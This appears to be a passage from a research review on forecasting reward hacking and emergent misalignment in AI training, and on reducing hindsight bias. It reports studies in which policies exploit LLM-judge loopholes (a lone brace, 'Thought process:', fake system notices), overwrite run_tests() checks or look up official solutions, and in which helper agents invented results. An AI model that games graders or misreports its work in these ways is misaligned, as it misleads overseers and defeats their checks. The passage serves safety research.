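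Later accounts describe the survey in stronger terms but add no figures. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, for example, reports that a survey of experts showed the effect to be "highly unexpected." The survey is good evidence that some informed people were surprised, but it can't show what share of the field was surprised or that nobody could have predicted the effect.

### Readers who said they had expected it

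When the team announced the result, some people on Twitter replied that it was obvious. One, Will, argued that a model deliberately trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans replied by citing the survey. Will accepted that the researchers had been surprised but disagreed with them. According to *on emergent misalignment*, most people who claimed to have expected the result were misdescribing their earlier beliefs.

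The survey makes hindsight bias plausible but can't prove it in any particular person. People who reply to an announcement are also not representative of its readers. If 2 percent of 100,000 readers had expected the result, 2,000 people could honestly reply "of course," and the surprised majority would have no reason to.

Colin Fraser wrote that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to the blog post, the earlier prediction was that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This was correct but, like the 2016 warning about reward hacking, did not specify the behavior that occurred. Evans suggested the harder test of explaining the other findings as well. The misalignment mostly disappears if the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class, and it also appears after training on number sequences with bad associations,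 such as 666. Someone who found the main result obvious can ask whether they would have predicted these two.

The referees at *Nature*, which later accepted the team's paper, disagreed in a similar way. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the generalization from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising." A second referee first called it "an unexpected generalisation effect" and asked how it related to the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to whether a model refuses requests. In the next report, the same referee cited the refusal direction as the reason it "isn't surprising" that narrow training can undo refusal more broadly.

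The referee's claim that the result was unsurprising looks like hindsight bias, but the referee had never made a forecast and had a motive to call the result unsurprising, since they were arguing that the paper lacked novelty. The team replied that the referee had confused two effects. A model that no longer refuses will help a user who asks for something harmful, while the team's model gave harmful answers to harmless questions. If the team is right, the referee's explanation does not apply to their result.

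How surprising the result seems also depends on how it is described. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions the team had selected afterwards, but 6 percent on 48 questions it had registered in advance. A commenter on Ed and Anna's post pointed out that a GPT-4o model trained only to comply with harmful requests had reached almost the same rate on the registered questions, 5.2 percent. The team told the referees that its main contribution was showing that the effect exists, and that the newer GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on those questions. The researchers who were surprised by the mention of Hitler were judging one of the most extreme outputs, and might have been less surprised to read that about 6 percent of answers would be misaligned.

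### Forecasts of how research agents would fail

A survey about AI research agents came closer to asking about gaming itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. The agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the result.

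Before the main runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. The survey fully described how the agents would operate but did not include the research questions. One person skipped the open question about failures, so some totals below are eleven.

| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A review of "weak accept" or better | Median probability 30% | The reviewers firmly rejected both papers |
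| Minor findings that interest the original authors | Median probability 60% | The agents produced a few |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take | 10 of 12 expected them | Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests |
| A loop of errors that the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | The agents solved every technical problem except one software bug |
| Cherry-picking, or repeating analyses until one looks significant | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no significant reward hacking |
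| Misreporting or lying about an experiment's success | 4 of 11 expected it | Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agents caught every case |

Ten of the 12 respondents correctly expected shortcuts, but nine also expected the agents to get stuck, and the group badly underestimated the agents' engineering. If people later remember only the prediction about shortcuts, the group will seem to have understood the agents better than it did. A written record of both predictions makes the wrong one harder to forget.

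The two median probabilities have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16, both better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. But two papers make a very small test. If each paper independently had a 30 percent chance of a favorable review, the reviewers would reject both 49 percent of the time.

The forecasts about cherry-picking are the most relevant to gaming, and the team judged that most respondents got them wrong. The agents tended to start with impressive claims and then abandon them in favor of negative results. People can expect too much gaming as well as too little, and a list of exploits could not have shown that these respondents expected too much, because it includes only gaming that occurred.

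Whether the seven respondents' forecast was correct depends on how cherry-picking is defined. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented evidence to support a more compelling conclusion. Some collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. David Africa, who reviewed one of the papers, wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices," which is close to what the respondents had predicted. People who define cherry-picking after seeing the results already know which definition would make their forecast correct.

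Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris answered the survey, helped to formulate one of the research questions and reviewed the agent's paper on it. Nothing suggests that these overlapping roles changed the verdict, since both papers were poor, but a closer case would need a reviewer who had not made a forecast.

### Expecting a language model to choose as people do

People might fail to foresee what an AI system will do because they expect it to act as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and main analyses. Participants first made their own economic choices, involving risk, delayed rewards, sharing with others and strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if they came close to GPT-4o's average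 choice.

In every situation, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual participants also predicted that the chatbot would choose much as they personally had. He and colleagues describe the two tendencies with one formula. Let a be a person's own choice, A the average human choice, and b the difference between the model's choice and A. The person's prediction is then

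ρa + (1 − ρ)A + rb,

where ρ measures how far people project their own choice onto the model, and r measures how much of the model's real difference from humans they anticipate. An accurate forecaster has ρ = 0 and r = 1.

For example, suppose people give away $30 on average and the model gives $50, so b is 20. Someone who would personally give $40, with ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.25, predicts 12 + 21 + 5 = $38. The prediction is too low mainly because the person anticipates only a quarter of the $20 difference between the model and people.

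Participants with more experience of AI did not predict the model's choices more accurately, and He and colleagues found no evidence that they projected their own choices onto the model much less. In a second version of the experiment, other participants predicted human choices. They projected their own choices about as strongly, but their predictions were considerably more accurate because other people resemble them. Fischhoff's students had also used themselves as a guide to strangers.

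OpenAI's team may have made the same error with the boat race when it expected the agent to pursue points as human players do. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about exploits, because GPT-4o was making ordinary choices and nobody was training it to maximize a score. The participants' experience was also mostly in using AI, and people who train agents may have learned to expect less humanlike behavior. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own choices onto future models, but the gap between models and the average person could shrink.

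### Predictions about a mouse in a maze

The most detailed public forecasts concern a small neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. In 2023 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to commit to predictions before his team published its findings. In training, the mouse had always found cheese somewhere in the top-right corner of the maze. The main question was where the mouse would go when the cheese was elsewhere.

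As with emergent misalignment, this question was about generalization. The reward for reaching the cheese matched what the designers wanted, and the mouse earned it as they intended.

Members of Turner's team had written down their own predictions throughout the project to protect themselves from hindsight bias. Turner addressed readers who might later want to say "I knew this would happen," and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. He also asked readers not to treat the team's sharing of its work as a clue to the results. Readers who assume that researchers publish only successes will expect their methods to have worked, a problem that Evans's team avoided with its list.

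Many of the questions required probabilities, and the answers varied widely. One was whether the network would have a single objective toward which it plans. Four commenters gave this 0.5, 10, 10 and 80 percent. The team later concluded that the network had not learned a single goal, which gives the 80 percent forecast a Brier score of 0.64 and each 10 percent forecast a score of 0.01. However, Turner favored a theory that trained systems have several goals, activated by different situations, so the team had a stake in the conclusion.

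Turner also asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places, in at least three-quarters of mazes, by changing only a tiny fraction of the values inside the network. For the smallest fraction, one-hundredth of a percent, five commenters gave probabilities between 1 and 40 percent. The team redirected the mouse by changing a single value out of tens of thousands, but this worked reliably only for places toward the upper right. This question was harder to settle because, despite its exact percentages, deciding whether those places count as "a range" takes judgment.

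The commenters had chosen to take part, and one admitted they had talked with the team about some of the results. Another liked the exercise but suggested recording the assumptions behind each prediction, in the form "if x holds, I expect y." Otherwise, someone whose prediction fails can blame a minor assumption and keep the belief that caused the error.

The team also made its own predictions. Turner expected the mouse to be drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path. The first analysis supported this, but it also suggested that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork in its path was farther from the top-right corner, the opposite of what the team had expected. When team members Peli and Alex repeated the analysis more carefully, they found only weak evidence for the effect Turner had predicted, and the unexpected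 effect turned out to be a statistical artifact. If the team had not recorded its expectation, it could easily have found a reason for the unexpected effect and come to think of it as obvious.

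## Forecasts of reward hacking recorded before training

The readers who predicted where the mouse would go relied on judgment. In the autumn of 2026, three teams published methods that calculate a forecast from measurements of the policy, the grader or the training data, all taken before training. One method predicts which exploit a policy will learn first, another predicts when hacking will take over a training run, and the third predicts which bad behaviors a set of training examples will cause. A calculated forecast doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but results that the designers have already seen can influence how they build the method. When they fixed the forecast therefore matters as well as how accurate it was.

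### Which flaw in an AI grader a policy exploits first

A correct answer to a math problem can take many forms, so developers often have a language model judge whether the policy's answer matches the right one. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A developer can easily test which patterns a judge accepts, but a judge may accept several, and the test doesn't show which one a policy will learn to use.

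Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Say the policy writes N responses per training step and produces a pattern with probability p, and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability f. On average, the pattern then earns

N × p × f

rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues call this the pattern's exposure, and they expect the policy to exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

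In these experiments, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. A pattern that it produces 1.5 percent of the time, and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, earns 256 × 0.015 × 0.60, or about 2.3 rewards per step. A second pattern that it produces only 0.4 percent of the time, but that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, earns about 0.9. Someone who had tested only the judge would predict that the policy would learn the second pattern, and would probably be wrong.

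The policy was a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which hardly ever produces such patterns by itself. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of its responses for 14 kinds of pattern and found 19 instances. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. They therefore planted the patterns by training the policy further on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, so that each pattern made up 0.3 percent of the examples in one version, 1.2 percent in another and 4 percent in the third. The judges' weaknesses stayed the same, so if different patterns won in different versions, the likely cause was how often each version produced them.

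Before training, Lyu and colleagues tested each judge on 471 problems, sampled 4,000 responses from each policy on each set of training problems, and recorded the exposures. Each policy then trained for 300 steps with a judge as its only source of reward. A separate program, hidden from the policy, determined which answers were correct. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that used it and that the judge wrongly accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

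Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which involved seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produced a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 runs and the highest production rate in only 2. In five runs, it ranked first on neither rate.

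Exposure has a smaller advantage over acceptance rate on the easier question of which patterns policies exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern has higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 94 percent of the time. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict whether policies will exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three of its runs, but exploited the model it was made from, which had 93.3 percent accuracy, in only one.

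All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight tries. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy answer each problem eight times and reinforces answers that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, the strength with which the algorithm reinforces each accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is about 2.5 if the judge accepts one answer and 0.5 if it accepts six. On a hard problem, a fake answer is often the only one the judge accepts, so it gets a large boost.

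### Predictions for ten later runs

Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposures before the main runs but derived two other rules from the results. The first was that no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 had taken off. The second was that patterns with higher exposure had taken off sooner, with an exposure of x giving a first exploited step of roughly 281 / x^1.03, or about step 119 for the pattern that earns 2.3 rewards per step. Ten later runs are a stricter test because Lyu and colleagues recorded a prediction before each one.

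In four of them, Lyu and colleagues repeated a main run but blocked one pattern, as if a developer had patched that flaw. They correctly predicted the winner in three. Two of these predictions were fairly easy, because the blocked pattern had not won the original run, and the original winner won again. The third is more impressive, because they blocked the original winner and the pattern with the next-highest exposure won instead.

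In the fourth run, Lyu and colleagues also blocked the winner and expected a fake system notice to replace it, but a pattern that ranked third by exposure won. They point out that the judge accepted the notice 30 percent of the time, hardly more than the 26 percent for the policy's responses overall, so producing it gave little advantage. That makes the failure easy to understand afterwards, but their refined formula, which takes this into account, would have picked the wrong pattern too.

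The other six runs each had only two planted patterns, in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. The pairs were chosen so that the judge was more likely to accept one pattern and the policy was more likely to produce the other. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs.

| Predicted winner and its exposure | Other pattern and its exposure | Predicted step (90% window) | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|
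| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer, 3.33 | Claim that a proof exists, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| The same claim, 3.37 | Claim that a proof exists, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Opening brace, 4.33 | "Thought process:", 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Opening brace, 4.55 | "Thought process:", 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Claim that a proof exists, 3.23 | Fake system notice, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
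| Claim that a proof exists, 3.66 | Fake system notice, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

Acceptance rates alone would have given the wrong winner in the first four runs, and production rates alone in the last two. However, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy only if its two patterns clearly differed in exposure, so none of the runs was a close contest. In all six, the winner's exposure was more than twice the other's. The forecasts were less accurate about timing than about winners. Every exploit began within its predicted window, but the windows are wide, and all six exploits began before their predicted start times. If early and late starts were equally likely, the chance of all six being early would be 1 in 64.

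Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the first four runs in the table, the other pattern began to spread 10, 20 or 130 steps after the winner and had replaced it by the end. Once most answers in a group of eight use the winner, the group's average score approaches the winner's acceptance rate. The algorithm then favors any pattern the judge accepts more often than the winner, if the policy still produces it. A developer who used exposure to find and fix only the first loophole might soon encounter another.

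The most serious limitation is that the main runs were seeded, and none of the unseeded control runs showed any exploitation within 300 steps. In the main runs, winning patterns had earned at least 234 rewards before they rapidly became more common, which would take 7,800 steps at 0.03 rewards per step. The experiments therefore show which pattern wins once a policy produces several of them fairly often, but not which patterns a policy would begin to produce by itself. They also cover only one small model on math problems with whole-number answers.

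### When hacking takes over a training run

Developers who can't close every loophole may still want to know how long they can train before hacking dominates. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of hacking as the first training step where at least half of the model's responses are hacks. They trained two sizes of language model on programming problems and built one of two loopholes into each environment. In one, the prompt mentions that run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own version that approves anything. In the other, code earns full reward if it passes the examples in the prompt, so the model can memorize their answers. Their 325 runs took about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

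Deng and colleagues found that some policies with a higher starting rate of hacking took much longer to reach the onset, though a higher rate would seem to bring it sooner. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing within one run rather than different policies and training settings. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the order of the problems, the number of responses to each and the size of the updates all changed when the onset came.

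During training, the current rate of hacking can also be a poor predictor of the later rate. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score that researchers calculate from versions of a model saved during training. Versions that hacked less than 5 percent of the time but had a high score were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. Versions that hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time but had a low score reached only 25 percent.

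SimHack avoids relying on the starting rate alone by simulating the whole run. For each programming problem, it keeps the probabilities that the policy will solve the problem, hack it or do something else. At each simulated step it draws outcomes at random for the problems scheduled for that step. It then compares each outcome's reward with the average for that problem, much as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

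S(t+1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B),

where S holds the probabilities and B the outcomes just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, β adds new ones, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An outcome on one problem can change the probabilities for all the others, because a policy that learns to hack one problem may start to hack more of them. Deng and colleagues estimate α and β from real training runs.

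For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, under one set of training settings, which they call a recipe. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight different recipes and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator ordered the recipes perfectly.

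One recipe, with smaller updates, has an error of exactly zero, presumably because hacking never reached half of the responses in the real or the simulated runs. Deng and colleagues set the onset to the final step in such cases. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent. All eight recipes involved the run_tests() loophole, so the test shows that the simulator can transfer to a larger model and new settings, but not whether it can transfer to a new kind of exploit.

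Deng and colleagues also tried predicting the onset from five real runs of the same recipe. The average error was 23.5 percent and the rank correlation was 0.67. Both were worse than the simulator's because onsets varied so much between identical runs that five were too few for a reliable median.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to help choose the order of training problems. They designed several orders meant to delay hacking, used the simulator to select four, and then trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four simpler orders, one of them random. The selection counts as a forecast because it came before the training runs. But they did not train models on the designs they had rejected, so the delay may be due as much to the designs themselves as to the simulator's usefulness in choosing among them.

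They write that some of their findings confirm "gut feelings" that many researchers share, such as that hacking starts sooner when the policy writes more responses to each problem. They attribute this to a rare hack having more chances to appear. But if hacking had started later, someone could have explained that correct solutions also get more chances to appear and compete with the hacks. Nobody had recorded the gut feelings, so we can't tell how many researchers had them, how confident they were, or how many expected the opposite.

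### Forecasting misbehavior from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether fine-tuning on a given set of examples will make a model misbehave. Like the emergent misalignment survey, the paper mostly concerns unexpected generalization, but one of the 16 behaviors they measure is a tendency toward reward hacking.

Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 forecasting questions that combine 17 models, 32 datasets and the 16 behaviors. Each is about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase a particular behavior. Chen and colleagues give the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. They count the behavior as having increased only if the change is statistically significant and larger than harmless training data tends to cause in the same model. In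 one multiple-choice question about reward hacking, a student plans to judge advice on a research paper by the number of references it includes, and the bad answer is to add as many references as possible, relevant or not.

Chen and colleagues tested forecasters on 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets that they had kept out of the forecasting method's training. The behavior increased in 95 cases, or 22 percent. Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the behavior increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

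Seventeen frontier models were asked to forecast which datasets would cause emergent misalignment, given 100 of the training examples and a description of the model to be trained. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.653. Models asked to forecast the results of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance, at 0.448. Many of the forecasters' training data probably included discussion of emergent misalignment, since the finding was well known by then, but this evidently did not help them much in telling which datasets would cause it.

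Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the forecast into parts. Their method uses four numbers:

- how often the behavior increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward that behavior, which AI models judge after reading a sample of it
- the strongest such push toward any of the 16 behaviors
- how often the model already gives the bad answer before fine-tuning.

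A logistic regression combines these four measures into a probability. If all of them are average, the forecast is about 12 percent. If both measures of the dataset's push are one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48 percent. The method reached an AUROC of 0.801.

AUROC measures only the ranking, so a forecaster can do well on it with probabilities that are all far too high. The Brier score penalizes that. Always forecasting 22 percent would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The method got 0.134, about a fifth lower. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, combine the same four numbers, the AUROC was almost as good at 0.785, but the Brier score was 0.206, worse than always forecasting 22 percent.

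Much of the method's success comes from knowing which behaviors increase often. That information alone gives an AUROC of 0.713, higher than that of any prompted frontier model. But it cannot help choose between datasets, because it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given behavior. Among cases involving the same behavior, reading the data raises the AUROC from 0.700 to about 0.80. The method provides little information about which models are most susceptible to a dataset, and Chen and colleagues describe it as mostly an estimate of how hazardous the dataset is.

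The 426 test cases are not fully independent, because they come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset. When Chen and colleagues divided the benchmark differently 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Picking a bad answer on a multiple-choice test is also only a stand-in for misbehaving in conversation. Removing training examples that the method flagged usually improved the test results but had no clear benefit in longer simulated conversations.

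Chen and colleagues kept the test answers out of their design decisions, and Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator without the runs it had to predict. Lyu and colleagues went further by recording a prediction before the run started, when even the researchers could not know the answer.

### Other registered predictions

Two other studies from the same autumn registered predictions about reward hacking, and some of the predictions failed. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to stop policies that were already hacking in about a quarter of their responses, using a reliable check that could be applied to only some answers. From each run's starting point, they calculated whether the first updates would on balance reinforce or discourage hacks, and used this to predict whether hacking would die out. They were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 preregistered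 runs. This result is good but not overwhelming, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in at least 8 of the 16. The calculation also failed to identify the best rule for choosing which answers to check. One rule looked better by this measure than the rule that Li and colleagues recommend, but did worse in training.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether language models invent references because training rewards answers that look well supported. Before putting 900 questions to models from different stages of training, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the titles to use if the results were negative. The later stages of training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. But Naboulsi had registered a prediction that the rise would be greatest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and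 it wasn't. Naboulsi concluded that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that the study had not proved it. Without the registered prediction, the large overall rise could easily have been mistaken for confirmation. The models had already finished training, so the prediction concerned test results rather than the effects of training.

### Ranking listed exploits and thinking of new ones

All three forecasting methods are limited to failures that somebody has already listed. Lyu and colleagues took their 14 patterns from two earlier papers on the weaknesses of AI judges. Deng and colleagues built both loopholes into their environments, and the run_tests() loophole also appears in an environment that Li and colleagues took from previous research. The 16 behaviors in AlignmentForecastBench come from earlier studies and from AI companies' reports on their own models.

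To name an exploit in advance, a forecaster must have it on their list and then pick it from that list. If the exploit is listed with probability c, and the forecaster picks a listed exploit with probability a, the chance of success is c × a. The 12 correct results out of 12 in the main runs are evidence that a can be high, but they don't measure c, because Lyu and colleagues had planted every pattern on their list. If a list covered only 30 percent of the exploits that policies go on to find, even a forecaster who ranked perfectly would name the right one at most 30 percent of the time.

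Ofria's digital organisms illustrate the difference between thinking of a behavior and estimating its likelihood. It had not occurred to Ofria that the organisms might stop copying when they recognized the test environment. Anyone who had thought of this could have estimated how likely it was.

Unlisted exploits can also go unmeasured. Lyu and colleagues defined exploitation as the spread of one of the 14 listed patterns. If the policy had found only an unlisted one, the run would have been counted as free of exploitation, even though the hidden answer checker would have marked those answers wrong. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses fixed rules to sort cheating by 13 frontier models into six categories, and warns that the rules may miss new strategies from future models.

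In *reward hacking indicators*, the research group EleutherAI tried to predict from early in training which kinds of programming exploit a model would eventually use. The best method ranked all 16 test cases perfectly, but EleutherAI considers the task too easy because it mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other material. It also warns that a model can find exploits that nobody is monitoring. Most of the early exploits were not deliberate. Of the 56 found at one early stage, 62.5 percent followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass," and looked like ordinary attempts that happened to fool the grader. People who list possible exploits by asking how they themselves would cheat may miss these.

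Exposure suggests a way to find some unlisted exploits without imagining them first. In the main runs, every exploited pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, or about 30 accepted instances in 4,000 sampled responses. Someone who read all the wrong answers the judge accepted, instead of searching for 14 known patterns, should therefore find any exploit already common enough to spread early in training. However, they would be noticing the exploit rather than predicting it. They would also miss exploits that a policy has to build up gradually. For example, an untrained boat-racing agent is very unlikely to circle the lagoon and time its passes to the reappearing targets.

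AI agents can actively search for loopholes without a list to work from, and they can find exploits that no person had considered. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a project in which agents tried to cheat on 1,968 programming tasks and succeeded on 323 (16 percent). A successful exploit shows only that a loophole exists, so someone still has to estimate whether a policy in training would discover it.

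The developers of the MiMo-V2.6 language models had agents search the training environments for loopholes in several rounds, and fixed the ones they found. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), they kept checking for hacks throughout training because a policy may discover shortcuts that the search missed. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on another system, says more directly that although its developers had inspected their environments beforehand, "the real test came during training," when increasingly capable AI systems were trying to maximize the reward. The developers made 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during the run. Some repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no text, rather than closing loopholes. Others stopped the environment from giving away the answer. In one set of programming tasks, for example, the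 policy could look up the official solution in the project's version history.

Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some behaviors out when building a forecasting method, then testing whether it can still warn that a dataset will cause some kind of misbehavior. This would come closer to testing whether the method can warn of unlisted failures. However, the researchers would still have to choose which behaviors to leave out, so somebody would already have thought of each one.

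## Reducing the bias and pre-registering predictions of gaming behaviors

Most people who judge how predictable an exploit was have no recorded forecast to consult, so they decide after reading what the agent did. Psychologists have looked for ways to improve this kind of judgment since the 1970s, and many of the obvious remedies don't work.

Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, found that hindsight bias was not reduced by paying people for accuracy, urging them to try harder, warning them about the bias, showing them their earlier errors, or having them discuss the case in groups. Blank, Musch and Pohl say warnings have had limited success, but that a sizable reduction usually takes great effort. Gordon also cites a 1981 experiment by Pennington in which a long description of an event produced a stronger bias than a short one, perhaps because it gave people more facts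 to fit to the outcome. A thorough report on a failed training run could therefore make the exploit look more predictable than a brief one.

### Giving reasons for other outcomes

The remedy with the best record is having people explain how the event could have turned out differently, as Slovic and Fischhoff did. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues tested this on 194 neuropsychologists, in an experiment Roese and Vohs use to illustrate the method. Everyone read a patient's case history and considered three diagnoses: alcohol withdrawal, Alzheimer's disease and brain injury. The foresight group estimated the probability of each. The hindsight groups were told that a particular diagnosis was correct, then gave the probabilities they thought they would have estimated without knowing. Some participants in each group also wrote down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those told the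 answer, fewer showed the bias if they had written reasons, but the difference was only just statistically significant and some bias remained.

Someone reviewing the boat race could do the same exercise by writing one reason why the agent might have finished the course, one why it might have kept crashing, and one why it might have circled, before judging how predictable the circling was. Writing the reasons down seems to matter, because just asking people to think of other possibilities did not help in the flood experiment. The exercise may also work better for some people than others. Gordon describes a 1997 experiment in which it failed with professional judges who were evaluating auditors, though nobody has confirmed that result.

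Considering an opposing possibility may reduce hindsight bias without restoring what people would have thought beforehand. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who do this may settle on an answer between the two possibilities, or become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. If so, the exercise would also lower justified confidence, and a specialist who would have given an exploit a 90 percent chance might now say 70. Arkes's team rightly had a foresight group write reasons too, since this can show whether writing reasons changes people's answers when they don't know the outcome.

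Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, considered strategies for when people first think about an event and for when they look back on it. Both kinds have some support from research on memory. In a study by Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), people estimated physical quantities and later recalled their estimates after seeing the correct figures. Their recall was less biased if they had given a reason for each estimate. Poulton (1994), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, explains that a reason strengthens the memory of the forecast, and that asking for one at the time of recall also helps. A developer who records "20 percent, because the targets reappear" should therefore remember the 20 percent better than one who records only the number.

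The bias also depends on when people make the judgment and what they look at. Roese and Vohs report that it grows with time after the event, and suggest that people may judge best within a few hours, once strong emotions have faded. They also describe an experiment on traffic accidents in which a computer animation more than doubled the bias compared with text and a diagram. Many people know the boat race from OpenAI's video of the boat circling, which may have made the outcome seem more inevitable than a written account would have.

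People who watch events unfold can also misremember when they became confident of the outcome. In a 2009 experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese, participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events developed. Afterwards they remembered quite accurately how their confidence had grown, but placed the whole pattern too early. Engineers could avoid this error by recording a new forecast at fixed points during training.

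### When listing alternatives backfires

Asking for many alternatives can backfire, as asking for ten did in the experiments on the war in Nepal in *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002). In the second experiment, 79 students read about the war. Some were told who had won, half of them that it was the British and half that it was the Gurkhas. Some of these students then had to list two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. They then estimated the probability they would have given the reported winner had they not been told the result.

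| Group | Average probability for the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48.3% |
| Told who won, listed nothing | 58.2% |
| Told who won, asked for two thoughts | 54.3% |
| Told who won, asked for ten thoughts | 68.0% |

Asking for ten thoughts roughly doubled the bias, from 9.9 points to 19.7. The evidence that asking for two reduced it is much weaker. That group averaged 3.9 points lower than the group that listed none, a difference that could easily be chance with about 20 students in each group.

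Students asked for ten thoughts listed nearly nine on average but found the task hard, rating its difficulty at a median of 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3 for those asked for two. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) tested whether such difficulty causes the backfire, using a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve thoughts increased the bias unless participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives.

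The same problem could arise before training, when a team looks for loopholes. A reviewer who has to name ten ways for an agent to cheat, and gets stuck after six, may conclude that the environment is fairly safe. The team would do better to ask each of ten reviewers for two or three ways and combine the answers. The organizer could also tell them that getting stuck reflects how little anyone knows about a new environment.

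### Imagining failure and estimating what is missing

Hindsight makes events easier to explain, and a team can use this to its advantage. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied what they called prospective hindsight by asking people to explain events that had supposedly already happened or that might happen in the future. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain, and this mattered more than whether it was in the past or the future.

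The psychologist Gary Klein devised a planning exercise called the premortem. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has failed badly, and each writes down why. For a training run, the organizer might ask everyone to imagine that the policy has reached a record score but can't do the task, and to explain how it got the score. Assuming that the policy cheated makes people look for a mechanism, whereas they could answer "Could this policy cheat?" with just a yes or no.

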